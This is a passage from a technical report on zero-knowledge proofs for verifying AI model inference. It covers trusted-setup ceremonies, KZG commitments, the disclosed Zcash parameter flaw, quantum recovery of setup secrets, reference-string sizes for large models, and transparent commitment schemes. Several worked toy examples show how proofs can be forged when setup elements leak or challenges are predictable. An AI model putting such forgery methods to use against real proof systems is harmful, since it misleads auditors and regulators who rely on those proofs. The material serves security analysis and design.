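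An honest prover never needs α times the entry of a public wire, but the 2014 paper included these elements in the parameters. Suppose, using small, unhidden numbers, that α is 5, the private total is 10 and the entry for the output y is 3. A genuine proof that y = 1 contains 10 and 5·10 = 50, and the verifier computes 10 + 1·3 = 13.

Now a forger wants to claim that y = 4. The forger subtracts three times the entry for y from the first element, which gives 10 − 9 = 1. The verifier computes 1 + 4·3 = 13, the same sum as before, so the later checks still pass. The second element must now be 5·1 = 5, which the forger gets by subtracting 3·15 from 50. The 15 is α times the entry for y. It is one of the surplus elements, and without it the forger would need to know α.

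Anyone who had seen a genuine proof could therefore change its public inputs at will, which in Zcash made it possible to create coins. In a proof about a model, the public inputs are the question, the answer and the weight commitment, so the same flaw would let a customer with one genuine proof attribute any reply to any model.

The specification required the six contributors to compute the surplus elements, so following the protocol perfectly and erasing their shares would not have prevented the problem. Publishing the transcript, which is good practice, put those elements online. Ariel Gabizon, a Zcash engineer, found the flaw in March 2018. The company quietly took the transcript down, waited until the network had moved to Sapling's parameters, and disclosed the problem in February 2019.

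Wang and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. Zcash has some protection against undetected losses because it tracks the total number of coins in each private pool, which shows whether more have come out than went in. Proofs about models have no such balance to check, so outside parties depend on a published security proof that covers exactly the parameters released, including any intermediate values in the transcript.

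### The mathematical assumptions that remain

Security proofs for pairing-based systems rest on assumptions that nobody has proved. KZG relies on the q-strong Diffie–Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, an efficient attacker given G, tG, t²G and so on up to t^q G cannot output a number c of its choice together with 1/(t + c) times G. Setting c to −z gives the element that a KZG forger needs at the point z.

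This is a stronger assumption than assuming that nobody can compute t from tG, since the attacker also sees the other powers. In 2006 Jung Hee Cheon showed that an attacker who has t^d G for a suitable d can find t in roughly √(r/d) steps instead of √r, where r is the number of elements in the group. On a curve with about 2²⁵⁵ elements, a string with 2²⁸ entries reduces the work from about 2¹²⁷ steps to about 2¹¹³. That is still far more than anyone can compute, but the longer strings that large models need reduce security somewhat.

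The strong Diffie–Hellman assumption implies only that a prover cannot open one commitment to two different values at the same point. A claim about committed weights also requires that the provider know them. For this, PLONK's security proof uses the algebraic group model, which assumes that an attacker who outputs a group element knows how to build it from the elements it has received. Kohlweiss and colleagues made the same assumption. A KZG prover has received the encoded powers of t, so knowing how to build a commitment means knowing the coefficients of a polynomial. In the toy group, someone who outputs 52 must know a combination such as 3·1 + 0·7 + 1·49, which corresponds to the polynomial X² + 3. The extractor reads the weights from these coefficients.

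Real attackers are less restricted than those in the algebraic group model. They can hash a phrase to get a group element without knowing how to build it from the elements they were given, and they can work directly with the coordinates of a curve's points. A security proof in this model does not rule out such attacks, although nobody has found one that breaks the main systems.

The third assumption is the random oracle, the ideal hash function on which security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform rely. These proofs also require the hash that produces the random point r to include everything the prover has chosen. Suppose the designer of the neuron circuit's proof leaves out the commitment to Q. A forger who wants to claim that 10·3 is 9, when it is 8 modulo 11, uses O = 5X − 1 and learns that r is 5. Modulo 11, L(5)·R(5) − O(5) is 6 − 2 = 4, and (5 − 1)(5 − 2) is 1. The forger then commits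 to the constant Q = 4, and the verifier's equation holds.

Designers make this mistake repeatedly. According to PostQuantum's *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, the security firm OtterSec disclosed in March 2026 that six proof systems, each from a different team, had this type of fault. Another firm had documented it in 2022. Groth16 proofs avoid the problem because their random point is the secret t in the string, so the prover has no hash to compute, but the contributors' proofs of knowledge during setup still use a hash.

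All of this assumes a curve on which computing t from tG is infeasible. The Ethereum Foundation researchers' warning about BN254 therefore applies to the Perpetual Powers of Tau and Aztec's string, regardless of who contributed to them. Wang and colleagues list converting a string to another curve as an open research question, so for now moving to a safer curve requires another ceremony.

### How a quantum computer recovers the setup secret

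*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes "on-setup attacks", in which a quantum computer could calculate the setup secret from the public string. It would have to do this only once, and anyone who had the secret could then forge proofs with an ordinary computer.

The calculation uses Shor's algorithm. Let Q = tG, the second entry of the string. The quantum computer holds all pairs of numbers (a, b) at once, in a superposition, and computes aG − bQ for each. That equals (a − bt)G, so the pair (a + t, b + 1) gives the same result as (a, b). For t = 4 and exponents modulo 11, the pairs (0, 0), (4, 1), (8, 2) and (1, 3) all give zero. The quantum Fourier transform extracts information about this repeating pattern, which depends on t, and an ordinary computer then works out t.

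An algorithm that computes discrete logarithms needs only G and tG to recover t. The number of contributors and the care they took in erasing their shares make no difference, because all 141,416 shares in Ethereum's string multiply to a single number, t. Anyone with a machine that can run the algorithm can then forge proofs or sell t to someone else.

Babbush and colleagues write that the exploit works until somebody creates a new setup. A new setup would keep out people who had bought the old secret, but the owner of the quantum computer could run the same calculation on the new string, or on the old string with a share added. One calculation may also break several strings, because many projects started from the same contribution to the Perpetual Powers of Tau. If a project then added only a random beacon's public number, its secret is a known multiple of the old one.

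Reference strings also give an attacker plenty of time. Stealing a Bitcoin payment in transit means finding a key within about ten minutes, so Babbush and colleagues expect that only fast machines, such as those with superconducting qubits, could do it at first. A reference string stays the same for years, so a machine that takes months would be fast enough. Moving to a larger curve might protect a payment for a while but would do little to protect a string. Babbush and colleagues estimate that attacking a 1,024-bit curve would require almost five thousand logical qubits and about 64 times the running time.

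### How large a machine the attack needs

Estimates count logical qubits, each made of many physical qubits that correct one another's errors, and Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time. Babbush and colleagues give two versions of the attack, one with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other with at most 1,450 and 70 million. They calculate that either would fit on fewer than half a million physical qubits and take about 18 to 23 minutes on superconducting hardware with one error per thousand operations. Previous estimates were nearly 20 times higher.

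These figures are for secp256k1, the curve behind Bitcoin's signatures, which doesn't support pairings. Babbush and colleagues made no detailed estimates for the curves that SNARKs use, but they expect attacking BN254 to take only moderately more resources. BLS12-381 has 381-bit coordinates, so some of the machine's registers would have to be about 50% larger, but they still expect the first machines capable of such attacks to be able to break it. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an assessment of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, BLS12-381 is somewhat harder to break than secp256k1.

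The secret has about 255 bits on either curve, so the number of point additions stays roughly the same. Each addition takes about 2.2 times as much arithmetic, because the arithmetic grows with roughly the square of the coordinate length. Crudely scaling up the smaller of the two circuits gives about 1,800 logical qubits and 200 million Toffoli gates, which would take 50 minutes at the speed that Babbush and colleagues assume.

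Google researchers withheld their circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits exist. The method stayed secret for about two months, until Schrottenloher (2026) published a design with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates than theirs in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, congratulated Schrottenloher and now thinks such results should be published openly (Gidney, 2026, *The French have the Quantum Circuits*).

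Later estimates for secp256k1 are lower still. A public competition called ECDSA.Fail invited people to improve the circuit for adding two points, the step that the attack repeats most. The Block reported in *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) that the product of qubits and Toffoli gates fell by 86% in about two months, to less than half of Google's figure. Long, Pender and colleagues, who took part, caution in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) that the two groups counted resources differently. In *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (October 2026), Ivezic described a point addition that needs only 893 logical qubits.

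For a complete attack, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recent design with 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million Toffoli gates. One uncorrected error can spoil a run, so longer runs require better hardware. Guang and colleagues therefore split the attack into 102 runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million gates. This raises the total work nearly ninefold, which someone attacking a reference string can tolerate because the attack has no deadline. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) needs only 835 logical qubits, but its formula implies that the attack would take about two billion Toffoli gates.

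Other types of hardware might need far fewer physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that 26,000 neutral atoms could break P-256, a curve of similar size, in a few days. In *Could 30,000 Qubits Put Exposed Bitcoin Keys at Risk?*, Thompson (2026) reports an estimate that 30,000 qubits of a specialised design could break secp256k1 in about an hour.

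Nobody has built a machine close to any of these. The largest demonstration that PostQuantum cites made up to 96 logical qubits from 448 atoms, with much weaker error correction than the attack needs. Gidney estimates a chance between 10% and 50% that machines able to break such cryptography could exist "within years". Ethereum aims to replace its vulnerable cryptography by December 2029, according to The Block. If a developer picks a pairing-based system today for proofs about AI models, those proofs will probably stop being convincing evidence while regulators or courts may still want to consult them.

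### Old proofs and hidden weights

After a quantum break, as after any leak of the setup secret, old proofs would no longer count as evidence unless someone had recorded them beforehand. According to PostQuantum's summary of an analysis by the cryptologist Andreas Renz, verifiers will also accept new forgeries for as long as they accept the old system.

An evaluator who wants to keep a proof as evidence should therefore have it dated soon after it is made. One way is to hash the proof together with its statement and verifying key, and put the hash into a Bitcoin block. Anyone rewriting old blocks would have to redo the hashing that protects them, and Babbush and colleagues do not expect quantum computers to threaten this hashing in the next several decades. A timestamp signed with an elliptic-curve key is less secure, because a quantum computer that can compute t can also forge the signature.

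A proof's date has to precede the first time anyone computed t, and that moment may never become public. A government that had the first machine able to compute t could keep quiet about it and forge proofs that its own AI developers had complied with a treaty. Other states could reasonably doubt any proof from the years in which they suspect such a machine existed. Ethereum's exposure is shorter because, as *Quantum Horizon* notes, the network discards the data behind its KZG commitments after about 18 days, whereas proofs about safety tests or training runs may have to remain trustworthy for years.

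A developer that has kept the weights, the question and the answer can prove an old claim again with a hash-based system, which Shor's algorithm does not break. But the old weight commitment no longer identifies the model, because anyone who knows t can find other polynomials with the same commitment. So the new proof should refer to an ordinary hash of the weights, which the developer must have published and dated before the break.

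The weights stay hidden if the prover used the full zero-knowledge version of the proof system. A Groth16 proof has the same probability distribution whatever the private inputs are, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the weights from it. Knowing t does not help either. Fuchsbauer's result covers a malicious maker of the string who knew t from the start, provided the developer checked the string.

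Commitments without added randomness are less safe because a quantum computer can calculate p(t) from C_W = p(t)G, which gives one equation connecting all the weights. This equation reveals almost nothing about a model with billions of weights. But if the developer committed separately to short rows of a few dozen four-bit weights, each row's equation would usually have only one solution, which known methods could find. Adding a random multiple of a suitable polynomial to each commitment prevents this.

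The greater danger to secrecy comes from outside the proofs. If a developer sends its weights to an evaluator over a connection protected by elliptic-curve key exchange, an eavesdropper can record the traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer is available.

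## How long a string does a large model need?

A KZG string needs at least one entry for each coefficient of the longest polynomial the prover commits to. A large model has billions of weights, so putting them all into one polynomial would require a far longer string than any well-known ceremony has produced. Developers instead split the weights and the computation into pieces that share one string. Existing strings are long enough for this, but splitting adds work for the prover or the verifier.

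### One polynomial for the whole model

A developer can't shorten the string by using one entry for two weights. Suppose the weights 2 and 5 both use the entry 7 of the toy string 1, 7, 49. Together they add 7·2 + 7·5 = 49 to the commitment. The pairs 5 and 2 or 3 and 4 would add the same amount. The developer could later claim any of these pairs, so the commitment would no longer fix the weights.

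Proof systems usually pad a polynomial to a power of two. Thirteen billion weights therefore take 2³⁴ coefficients, because 2³³ is only 8.6 billion. At 48 bytes per entry on the curve BLS12-381, the string would be about 825 GB. The 400 billion weights of Llama 4 Maverick take 2³⁹ coefficients and a string of about 26 TB. Without padding, the strings would still be 624 GB and 19 TB.

The prover also commits to the values that the model computes along the way, which may outnumber the weights because their number grows with the length of the text. For 16,384 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters, *Sable* gives a count of about 6 × 10¹¹ committed numbers. *Sable* needs no structured string, but committing to that many numbers in one KZG polynomial would require a string of 2⁴⁰ entries, or 53 TB.

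PLONK and Marlin also limit how many numbers one polynomial can hold, however long the string is. They store a list as the polynomial's values on a special set of 2^k field elements, which allows a fast conversion from values to coefficients. The largest such set has 2²⁸ elements in the field used with BN254 and 2³² in the one used with BLS12-381, so 13 billion weights cannot fit in one polynomial over either field. Some newer schemes, such as HyperKZG, avoid this limit by using the listed numbers directly as coefficients.

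### The longest public strings

The Perpetual Powers of Tau supports circuits with up to 2²⁸ multiplications, and its string has more than 530 million powers, according to PSE. That is about twice the number of multiplications, because Groth16 multiplies the polynomials L and R, which doubles the degree. Developers adapted the ceremony's software from BN254 to BLS12-381 for the storage network Filecoin. Their string has more than 260 million powers, according to *Perpetual Powers of Tau (for BLS381)*.

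Ethereum's strings are much shorter. The Ethereum Foundation's *kzg special contributions* (2023) lists one with 4,096 (2¹²) entries. A contribution to the whole ceremony was 7.21 MB, so none of the ceremony's strings can have more than about 150,000 entries.

A single polynomial for 13 billion weights would therefore need a string 32 times as long as the Perpetual Powers of Tau, and one for Llama 4 Maverick would need a string about 1,000 times as long. According to *torrent sharing*, the ceremony's list of files, each contributor now downloads a 103 GB file and returns a 51 GB one. Only a third of this data is plain powers of t. The rest is for Groth16, and KZG commitments don't need it.

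A contribution to the Perpetual Powers of Tau takes about 24 hours on a rented machine with four virtual processors. Counting the multiplications suggests that the plain powers account for about seven of those hours. At that speed, a contributor would need nine days for a string of 2³⁴ entries and almost ten months for one of 2³⁹. Ten people contributing one after another to the longer string would take eight years. On BLS12-381, whose coordinates are longer, these times would roughly double. Better hardware helps somewhat. The developer who wrote the notes for *Powers of Tau*, a program for contributors, needed three hours on a laptop for a string a quarter as long, which is about twice as fast as the rented machine.

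A contributor could split the work among hundreds of machines, since each entry needs its own multiplication, but would then have to erase their secret share from every machine. Moving 26 TB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two and a half days in each direction. Few people would take part under these conditions. The long string would also be slightly weaker, since Cheon's attack would take only about 2¹⁰⁸ steps.

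### Splitting the weights

A developer can instead cut the weights into rows and commit to each row with the same string. Take the six weights 2, −1, 3, 0, 1 and 2. One polynomial for all six would need entries up to t⁵, but the toy string 1, 7, 49 is long enough for two rows of three. Modulo 101, the commitments are

> 2·1 − 1·7 + 3·49 = 142, which leaves 41
>
> 0·1 + 1·7 + 2·49 = 105, which leaves 4

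Sharing entries is safe here because the two rows have separate commitments, so the developer can't move a weight from one row to the other without changing both commitments.

Filecoin's string is long enough for rows of 2²⁷ weights. Llama 4 Maverick would have about 3,000 such rows, with commitments totaling 143 KB. With the 4,096-entry string from Ethereum's ceremony, it would have 98 million rows and 4.7 GB of commitments. Developers of very large models can therefore use an existing string instead of holding a new ceremony to get a longer one.

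Splitting does not reduce the work of committing, because the prover still handles every weight once. *zkLLMPoT* arranges weights in rows in the same way but uses group elements that need no secret. Its prover takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters to commit on one Nvidia A100 graphics card. At that rate, committing to Llama 4 Maverick would take 14 to 16 hours. Splitting adds work for the verifier, which has to combine the commitments of all the rows. *zkLLMPoT* keeps the verifier's total work low by making the number of rows about equal to their length.

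Wang and colleagues also point to SNARKs whose strings grow only with the square root of the computation's size. For 2³⁹ numbers, such a string would need fewer than a million entries.

### Opening many commitments at once

Without a shortcut, the prover would have to send a separate opening for each row. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) describe the usual way to avoid this in *ZKTorch*, their system for turning machine-learning models into proofs. The prover first states the value of every polynomial at the same point. The verifier then picks a random multiplier, and the prover uses it to combine all the polynomials into one, which it opens.

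The two rows above are the polynomials 2 − X + 3X² and X + 2X². At X = 2 their values are 12 and 10. If the multiplier is 5, the combined polynomial is the first plus five times the second, or 2 + 4X + 13X², and its value at 2 is 12 + 5·10 = 62. The verifier can compute the combined commitment itself as 41 + 5·4 = 61. The prover divides 13X² + 4X − 60 by X − 2 to get 13X + 30, and sends 13·7 + 30 = 121, which is 20 modulo 101. The verifier checks that 61 − 62 equals 20·(7 − 2) modulo 101. Both are 100, so one opening confirms both values.

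The prover must state the values before it learns the multiplier, which in a non-interactive proof is a hash of data that includes those values. If it knew that the multiplier would be 5, it could falsely claim 17 and 9, because 17 + 5·9 is also 62. With a multiplier of 6, the false values give 71 and the true ones give 72.

Batching replaces thousands of openings with one, but the prover still sends one value per polynomial, and the verifier does one group multiplication per commitment. For 3,000 rows, the multiplications take a fraction of a second. For 98 million rows, they would take many minutes, and the values alone would come to about 3 GB.

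### Splitting the computation

The string must also be long enough for the list of intermediate values. In *ZKTorch*, the prover commits to each table of numbers one row at a time, along its last dimension. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers becomes 4,096 polynomials with 4,096 coefficients each, instead of one with 16.8 million.

A developer can also cut the model between layers and prove each part separately. The prover commits to the values that pass from one part to the next, and the proofs for both parts refer to that commitment. In *NanoZK*, the proof for each part of a layer is 3.2 to 3.7 KB, and the proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 KB. *NanoZK* measured only small parts, with a full layer no more than 128 numbers wide, and projected the speed for GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

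Proof size and checking time grow with the number of parts. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce both by proving only some of the parts. They split Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, into 163 parts. The prover commits to all the values at the boundaries between parts, and a hash then selects three parts at random. The prover proves these three and the parts that contain the question and the answer. This took 1,259 seconds on a server with 2 TB of memory and no graphics card. The proof was 4.34 MiB and took 46.3 seconds to check.

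Even split up, the 70 billion weights did not all fit in the server's memory. They take up 2.24 TB as 32-byte field elements, so Lim and Yong kept them on disk and committed to them in batches.

Sampling greatly weakens the guarantee. If a provider falsifies one chunk in the middle, the sample has a 3 in 161 chance, or 1.9%, of including it. An auditor would need 37 independent checks of the same falsification to have a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 for a 95% chance. If the sample depends only on the provider's own commitments, the provider can also change them slightly and try again until the sample misses the false chunk. For GPT-2, Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. They therefore say the random choice must come from an outside source, after the provider has registered its commitments.

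Lim and Yong also found that proving time depends mostly on the weights, not the text. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens increased the proving time only from 94.8 to 99 seconds. They therefore combined twelve customers' requests into one proof, which took 181.9 seconds. Twelve separate proofs would take 6.5 times as long. The combined requests share one random sample, so if the sample misses a false chunk, it does so for every customer.

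### Merging many proofs into one

Splitting leaves the prover with thousands of small proofs. An accumulation scheme merges them so that the verifier runs the expensive pairing check only once. Suppose the prover has to show that 2·3 = 6 and that 4·5 = 20, and the random multiplier is 10. Adding ten times the second claim to the first turns the factors into 2 + 40 = 42 and 3 + 50 = 53, whose product is 2,226. This should equal

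> 6 + 10·22 + 100·20 = 2,226.

The 22 is the cross term, 2·5 + 4·3, and the prover must commit to it before learning the multiplier. If the prover had claimed that 4·5 is 21, the sum would be 2,326 and the check would almost certainly fail. In a real proof, commitments hide all these numbers. The merged claim has the same form as the original ones, apart from the extra term, so the prover can merge it with others.

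Chen and colleagues modified Mira, a scheme that adds proofs to the merged claim one at a time. In their version, the prover merges proofs in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on, which lets many processor threads work at once. For GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, this cut proving time from 8,663 to 1,398 seconds and checking time from 239 to 63 seconds.

Merging makes the prover do extra work for the cross terms. The verifier computes fewer pairings, but it still has to repeat every merge on the commitments and recompute the hashes that produced the multipliers. Checking therefore takes a minute here, whereas a single KZG opening takes milliseconds. Only 13 of the 20 kinds of basic step in *ZKTorch* support merging, so Chen and colleagues rewrote the models to use mostly those. For BERT, an older language model, the rewriting reduced the proving time from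 52,977 to 880 seconds.

### Preparing lookup tables in advance

A lookup table is also a polynomial, so the string needs at least one entry for each line of the table. A table with a line for every 32-bit number would need a string of at least 2³² entries. Designers avoid such tables by splitting numbers into digits. To compute an exponential, for example, *zkLLMPoT* looks up most of the exponent's digits in separate small tables and multiplies the results.

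Even when the string is long enough for the table, the prover may have to do work for every line of the table, including those it doesn't use. In *ZKTorch*, Chen and colleagues use a method called cq ("cached quotients") to avoid this. Before the first proof, someone uses the string to compute one group element for each line. During a proof, the prover combines only the elements for the lines it looked up. If it looks up 1,000 values in a million-line table, it combines at most 1,000 elements.

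A related method, cqlin, prepares a fixed matrix in the same way. A model does 16.8 million multiplications to multiply a row of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. After this preparation, the proving work grows with the length of the row rather than the size of the matrix.

In return, the prover needs a long preparation and a large file of prepared elements. The elements depend on the setup secret, so someone has to recompute them all after each update to the string. The prepared matrices also depend on the weights, so the developer has to recompute them whenever it retrains the model. Prepared lookup tables can stay the same after retraining, since they contain functions such as the exponential, which don't depend on the weights.

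### What developers have proved, and with which strings

EZKL and ZKML translate a model into a circuit for Halo2, a PLONK-type proof system. A system that uses Halo2 may or may not rely on a trusted setup, because Halo2 works with either KZG, which requires one, or a commitment that needs no secret, which *NanoZK* uses.

Chen and colleagues compare EZKL and ZKML with their own program, ZKTorch, but don't say where the strings for the first two came from. EZKL took 966 seconds to prove a version of nanoGPT with one million parameters. ZKML took 3,601 seconds to prove GPT-2, which has 117 million, while ZKTorch took 599 seconds on the same server. These times are already out of date, since *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds.

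Axiom, a company that proves facts about Ethereum's history, shows how a Halo2 developer who uses KZG can document the string. Ethereum's string was too short for Axiom's circuits. According to Axiom's *KZG Trusted Setup*, the company took a particular file from the Perpetual Powers of Tau, converted it to Halo2's format and published the commands so anyone can repeat the conversion.

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) presented zkLLM as the first zero-knowledge proof system designed for large language models. They suggested that model owners could use it to answer law enforcement agencies without revealing weights. They reported proving models with 13 billion parameters on graphics cards in under 15 minutes, with proofs smaller than 200 kB.

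Other researchers' papers differ on zkLLM's commitment scheme. *Sable* describes it as pairing-based, which would suggest a structured string. But *zkLLMPoT* reuses zkLLM's BLS12-381 code with the commitments of Hyrax, a system without a trusted setup. zkLLM probably uses Hyrax commitments too. BLS12-381 supports pairings, but a proof system can use the curve without them.

ZKTorch uses KZG on BN254. Chen and colleagues write that its reference string comes from a powers-of-tau ceremony, but they don't name the ceremony. They ran all their measurements on one server with 64 processor threads and 4 TB of memory. For Llama 2 7B with a single token of input, proving took 44 minutes and checking took 100 seconds. Image models can take much longer. For 3D-UNet, which marks tumours in medical scans and has only 19 million parameters, proving took six and a half days and checking took four hours.

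Lim and Yong use HyperKZG, also on BN254, with a string their own software generated for testing. They state that this setup is not secure, so their measurements show only the method's speed.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Commitment | Source of the string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZKL | nanoGPT, 1 million parameters | not stated | 966 s | not stated | not stated (Halo2) | not stated |
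| ZKML | GPT-2, 117 million | 64 threads, 4 TB memory | 3,601 s | not stated | not stated (Halo2) | not stated |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | graphics cards | under 15 min | under 200 kB | probably Hyrax | none needed with Hyrax |
| ZKTorch | Llama 2 7B, one token | 64 threads, 4 TB memory | 2,645.5 s | 22.85 MB | KZG on BN254 | an unnamed ceremony |
| Lim and Yong | Llama 2 70B, 5 of 163 chunks | 2 TB memory, no graphics card | 1,259 s | 4.34 MiB | HyperKZG on BN254 | generated for testing |

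Outsiders could not rely on any of the KZG proofs in the table as published, because they can't check who made the strings. The developers could fix this without another ceremony by switching to a documented string. Wang and colleagues listed the record of the Perpetual Powers of Tau as incomplete, but the ceremony's file list now includes a 103 GB folder of proofs linking the latest string to the start of the series. An auditor can download it and check the whole chain.

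However, that string is on BN254, the curve that the Ethereum Foundation researchers now consider insecure. Developers who move to BLS12-381 can use Filecoin's string, for which Wang and colleagues list 19 contributions and a complete public record. These developers would have to commit to their weights and prepare their tables again.

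## What do proofs without a trusted setup rest on, and what do they cost for a large model?

A transparent proof system also has public parameters, but anyone can recompute them, so nobody has to trust whoever made them. Designers can either keep elliptic-curve commitments and generate the group elements by hashing, or build commitments from an error-correcting code and a hash function instead. Both approaches replace the setup secret with assumptions, and make proofs longer or computation slower.

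### Group elements made by hashing

A commitment to a row of numbers uses one group element, called a generator, for each number. A transparent system makes the generators by hashing a fixed phrase followed by 1 to get G₁, the phrase followed by 2 to get G₂, and so on. The commitment to the weights w₁ and w₂ is then w₁G₁ + w₂G₂. Because the generators come from a hash, nobody knows what number G₁ must be multiplied by to give G₂.

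A KZG check is fast because the string has a pattern, so the verifier needs only G and tG, however long the string is. The list of generators here has no pattern, so the verifier has to work through all of it, in a procedure called an inner-product argument. For a row of two numbers, the prover first sends two group elements, w₂G₁ and w₁G₂. The verifier then picks a random number u, the prover shortens the row to the single number w₁ + u·w₂, and the verifier shortens the list to the single generator G₁ + G₂/u. The product of that number and that generator equals the old commitment plus u times the first element and 1/u times the second, so the verifier can compute the commitment to the shorter row.

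In the toy group modulo 101, let G₁ = 10 and G₂ = 30, and let the weights be 2 and 3. The commitment is 2·10 + 3·30 = 110, which is 9 modulo 101. The prover sends 3·10 = 30 and 2·30 = 60. For u = 2, 1/u is 51, because 2·51 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101. The new weight is 2 + 2·3 = 8, and the new generator is 10 + 51·30 = 1,540, which is 25 modulo 101. Their product is 200, which is 99 modulo 101. The verifier gets the same result from 9 + 2·30 + 51·60 = 3,129.

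A row of a billion weights takes 30 such rounds with two group elements each, so the proof stays short, but the verifier has to combine a billion generators. *NanoZK* uses this kind of commitment. As its circuit for attention (the part of a language model that relates words to one another) grew from 2¹⁴ to 2²² rows, the proof grew only from 5.2 to 5.8 KB, while checking time roughly doubled with each doubling of the circuit, from 13 milliseconds to 3.4 seconds.

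ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3, belongs to the same family. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* confusingly describes it as needing no trusted setup but also as using a "universal and updatable" structured reference string. Its proof system, Kimchi, is a relative of PLONK that runs on the two Pasta curves. KZG can't work on these curves because they have no usable pairing. Kimchi instead uses inner-product commitments with hashed generators, and its "string" is a list that contains no secret.

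ZK-DeepSeek cuts each matrix into segments and proves them separately. It then merges the proofs in pairs, each time proving that the two earlier proofs pass, until one proof of constant size remains. It needs two elliptic curves because a circuit on one can efficiently express the arithmetic of the other.

To avoid proving every multiplication in a matrix product, the prover combines the matrix's columns using a random number z. For example, multiplying the inputs (2, 3) by a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 4) gives the outputs 7 and 10. For z = 5, the rows become 2 − 5 = −3 and 1 + 20 = 21, and 2·(−3) + 3·21 = 57 equals 7 + 5·10. Two multiplications by the inputs therefore check a product that took four. According to the paper, the prover can also reuse a proof about a weight matrix in later multiplications. This saves a lot of work, but the reused proof depends on z. A provider who knows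 that z is 5 could claim the outputs 12 and 9, because 12 + 5·9 is also 57. An auditor should therefore find out whether the provider fixes its outputs before it learns z.

Inner-product systems have no setup secret to steal, but a quantum computer could break them by finding the number relating G₁ to G₂. Anyone who knows that number can shift value from one weight to another without changing the commitment. According to PostQuantum, these systems are harder to repair than PLONK with KZG. Designers can replace KZG with a hash-based commitment and keep PLONK's circuit and statement, but the repeated halving in an inner-product system is part of its verification equation.

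### A commitment made from a code and a hash function

Take four weights, 2, −1, 3 and 1, and work modulo 17. The prover first encodes them. It treats them as the coefficients of f(X) = 2 − X + 3X² + X³ and evaluates this polynomial at eight points, ±1, ±2, ±4 and ±8:

| x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| f(−x) | 5 | 8 | 7 | 13 |

This is a Reed–Solomon code, which CDs also use to correct errors caused by scratches. Four values are enough to determine f, so half of the table is redundant. Two different polynomials of degree 3 or less agree at no more than three points, so the tables for two different sets of weights differ in at least five of the eight places. A valid table is called a codeword.

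Next the prover hashes each column of the table and combines the hashes into a Merkle root, which is the commitment.

The prover then folds the polynomial. The even powers of f give E(Y) = 2 + 3Y, and the odd powers give O(Y) = −1 + Y, so that f(X) = E(X²) + X·O(X²). The verifier picks a random number, say 3, and the prover forms g = E + 3·O = −1 + 6Y, which has half as many coefficients as f. At the squares 1, 4, 16 and 13, g has the values 5, 6, 10 and 9 modulo 17. The prover commits to these values with a second Merkle root. It then folds again with another random number, say 5, which leaves the single number −1 + 5·6 = 29, or 12 modulo 17, and sends that number openly.

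Finally the verifier spot-checks the folding. Suppose it picks x = 2. The prover opens f(2) = 3 and f(−2) = 8 from the first tree, and the verifier computes

> (3 + 8)/2 = 14 and (3 − 8)/(2·2) = 3, so g(4) = 14 + 3·3 = 23, which leaves 6.

The prover opens g(4) = 6 and g(−4) = 9 from the second tree. The 6 matches the earlier result. The same calculation on 6 and 9 gives 16 and 6, and 16 + 5·6 = 46, which is 12 modulo 17 and matches the final number. A prover who committed to eight arbitrary numbers could still make up a second table and a final value, but the folding would then fail at many positions, and each spot-check has a good chance of finding one.

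To prove a value of f at a new point, the prover uses the same division as in KZG. Here f(3) = 53, which is 2 modulo 17, so (f(X) − 2)/(X − 3) is a polynomial, X² + 6X. The verifier can compute any entry in this quotient's table from the opened entries of f. At x = 2, for example, the entry is (3 − 2)/(2 − 3) = −1, which is 16 modulo 17. The prover then folds the quotient's table and lets the verifier spot-check it. If the prover falsely claimed that f(3) was 4, no polynomial of degree 2 would fit the table.

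The procedure uses only arithmetic and hashing. Elliptic-curve systems need field elements of about 254 bits, whereas hash-based systems can use much smaller ones, which computers process faster. FlashProve uses a 64-bit field and *Sable* a 31-bit one.

### Sumcheck

Most of a model's work consists of long weighted sums, and sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. The neuron from the first section has weights 2 and −1, inputs 2 and 3, and output 1. The line A(X) = 2 − 3X passes through the two weights at X = 0 and X = 1, and B(X) = 2 + X passes through the inputs. The prover sends their product, s(X) = 4 − 4X − 3X². The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 4 − 3 = 1, then picks a random point, say 5, and asks the prover for A(5) = −13 and B(5) = 7. Their product matches s(5) = −91. The verifier now only has to check one value of A and one of B, which it can do using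 polynomial commitments. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes twelve rounds. *Sable* bounds the chance that a false sum passes by the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomials the prover sends, divided by the size of the field the random points come from. For these twelve rounds, with *Sable*'s field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, the chance is at most about 24 in 2¹²⁴.

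### How far a committed table may stray

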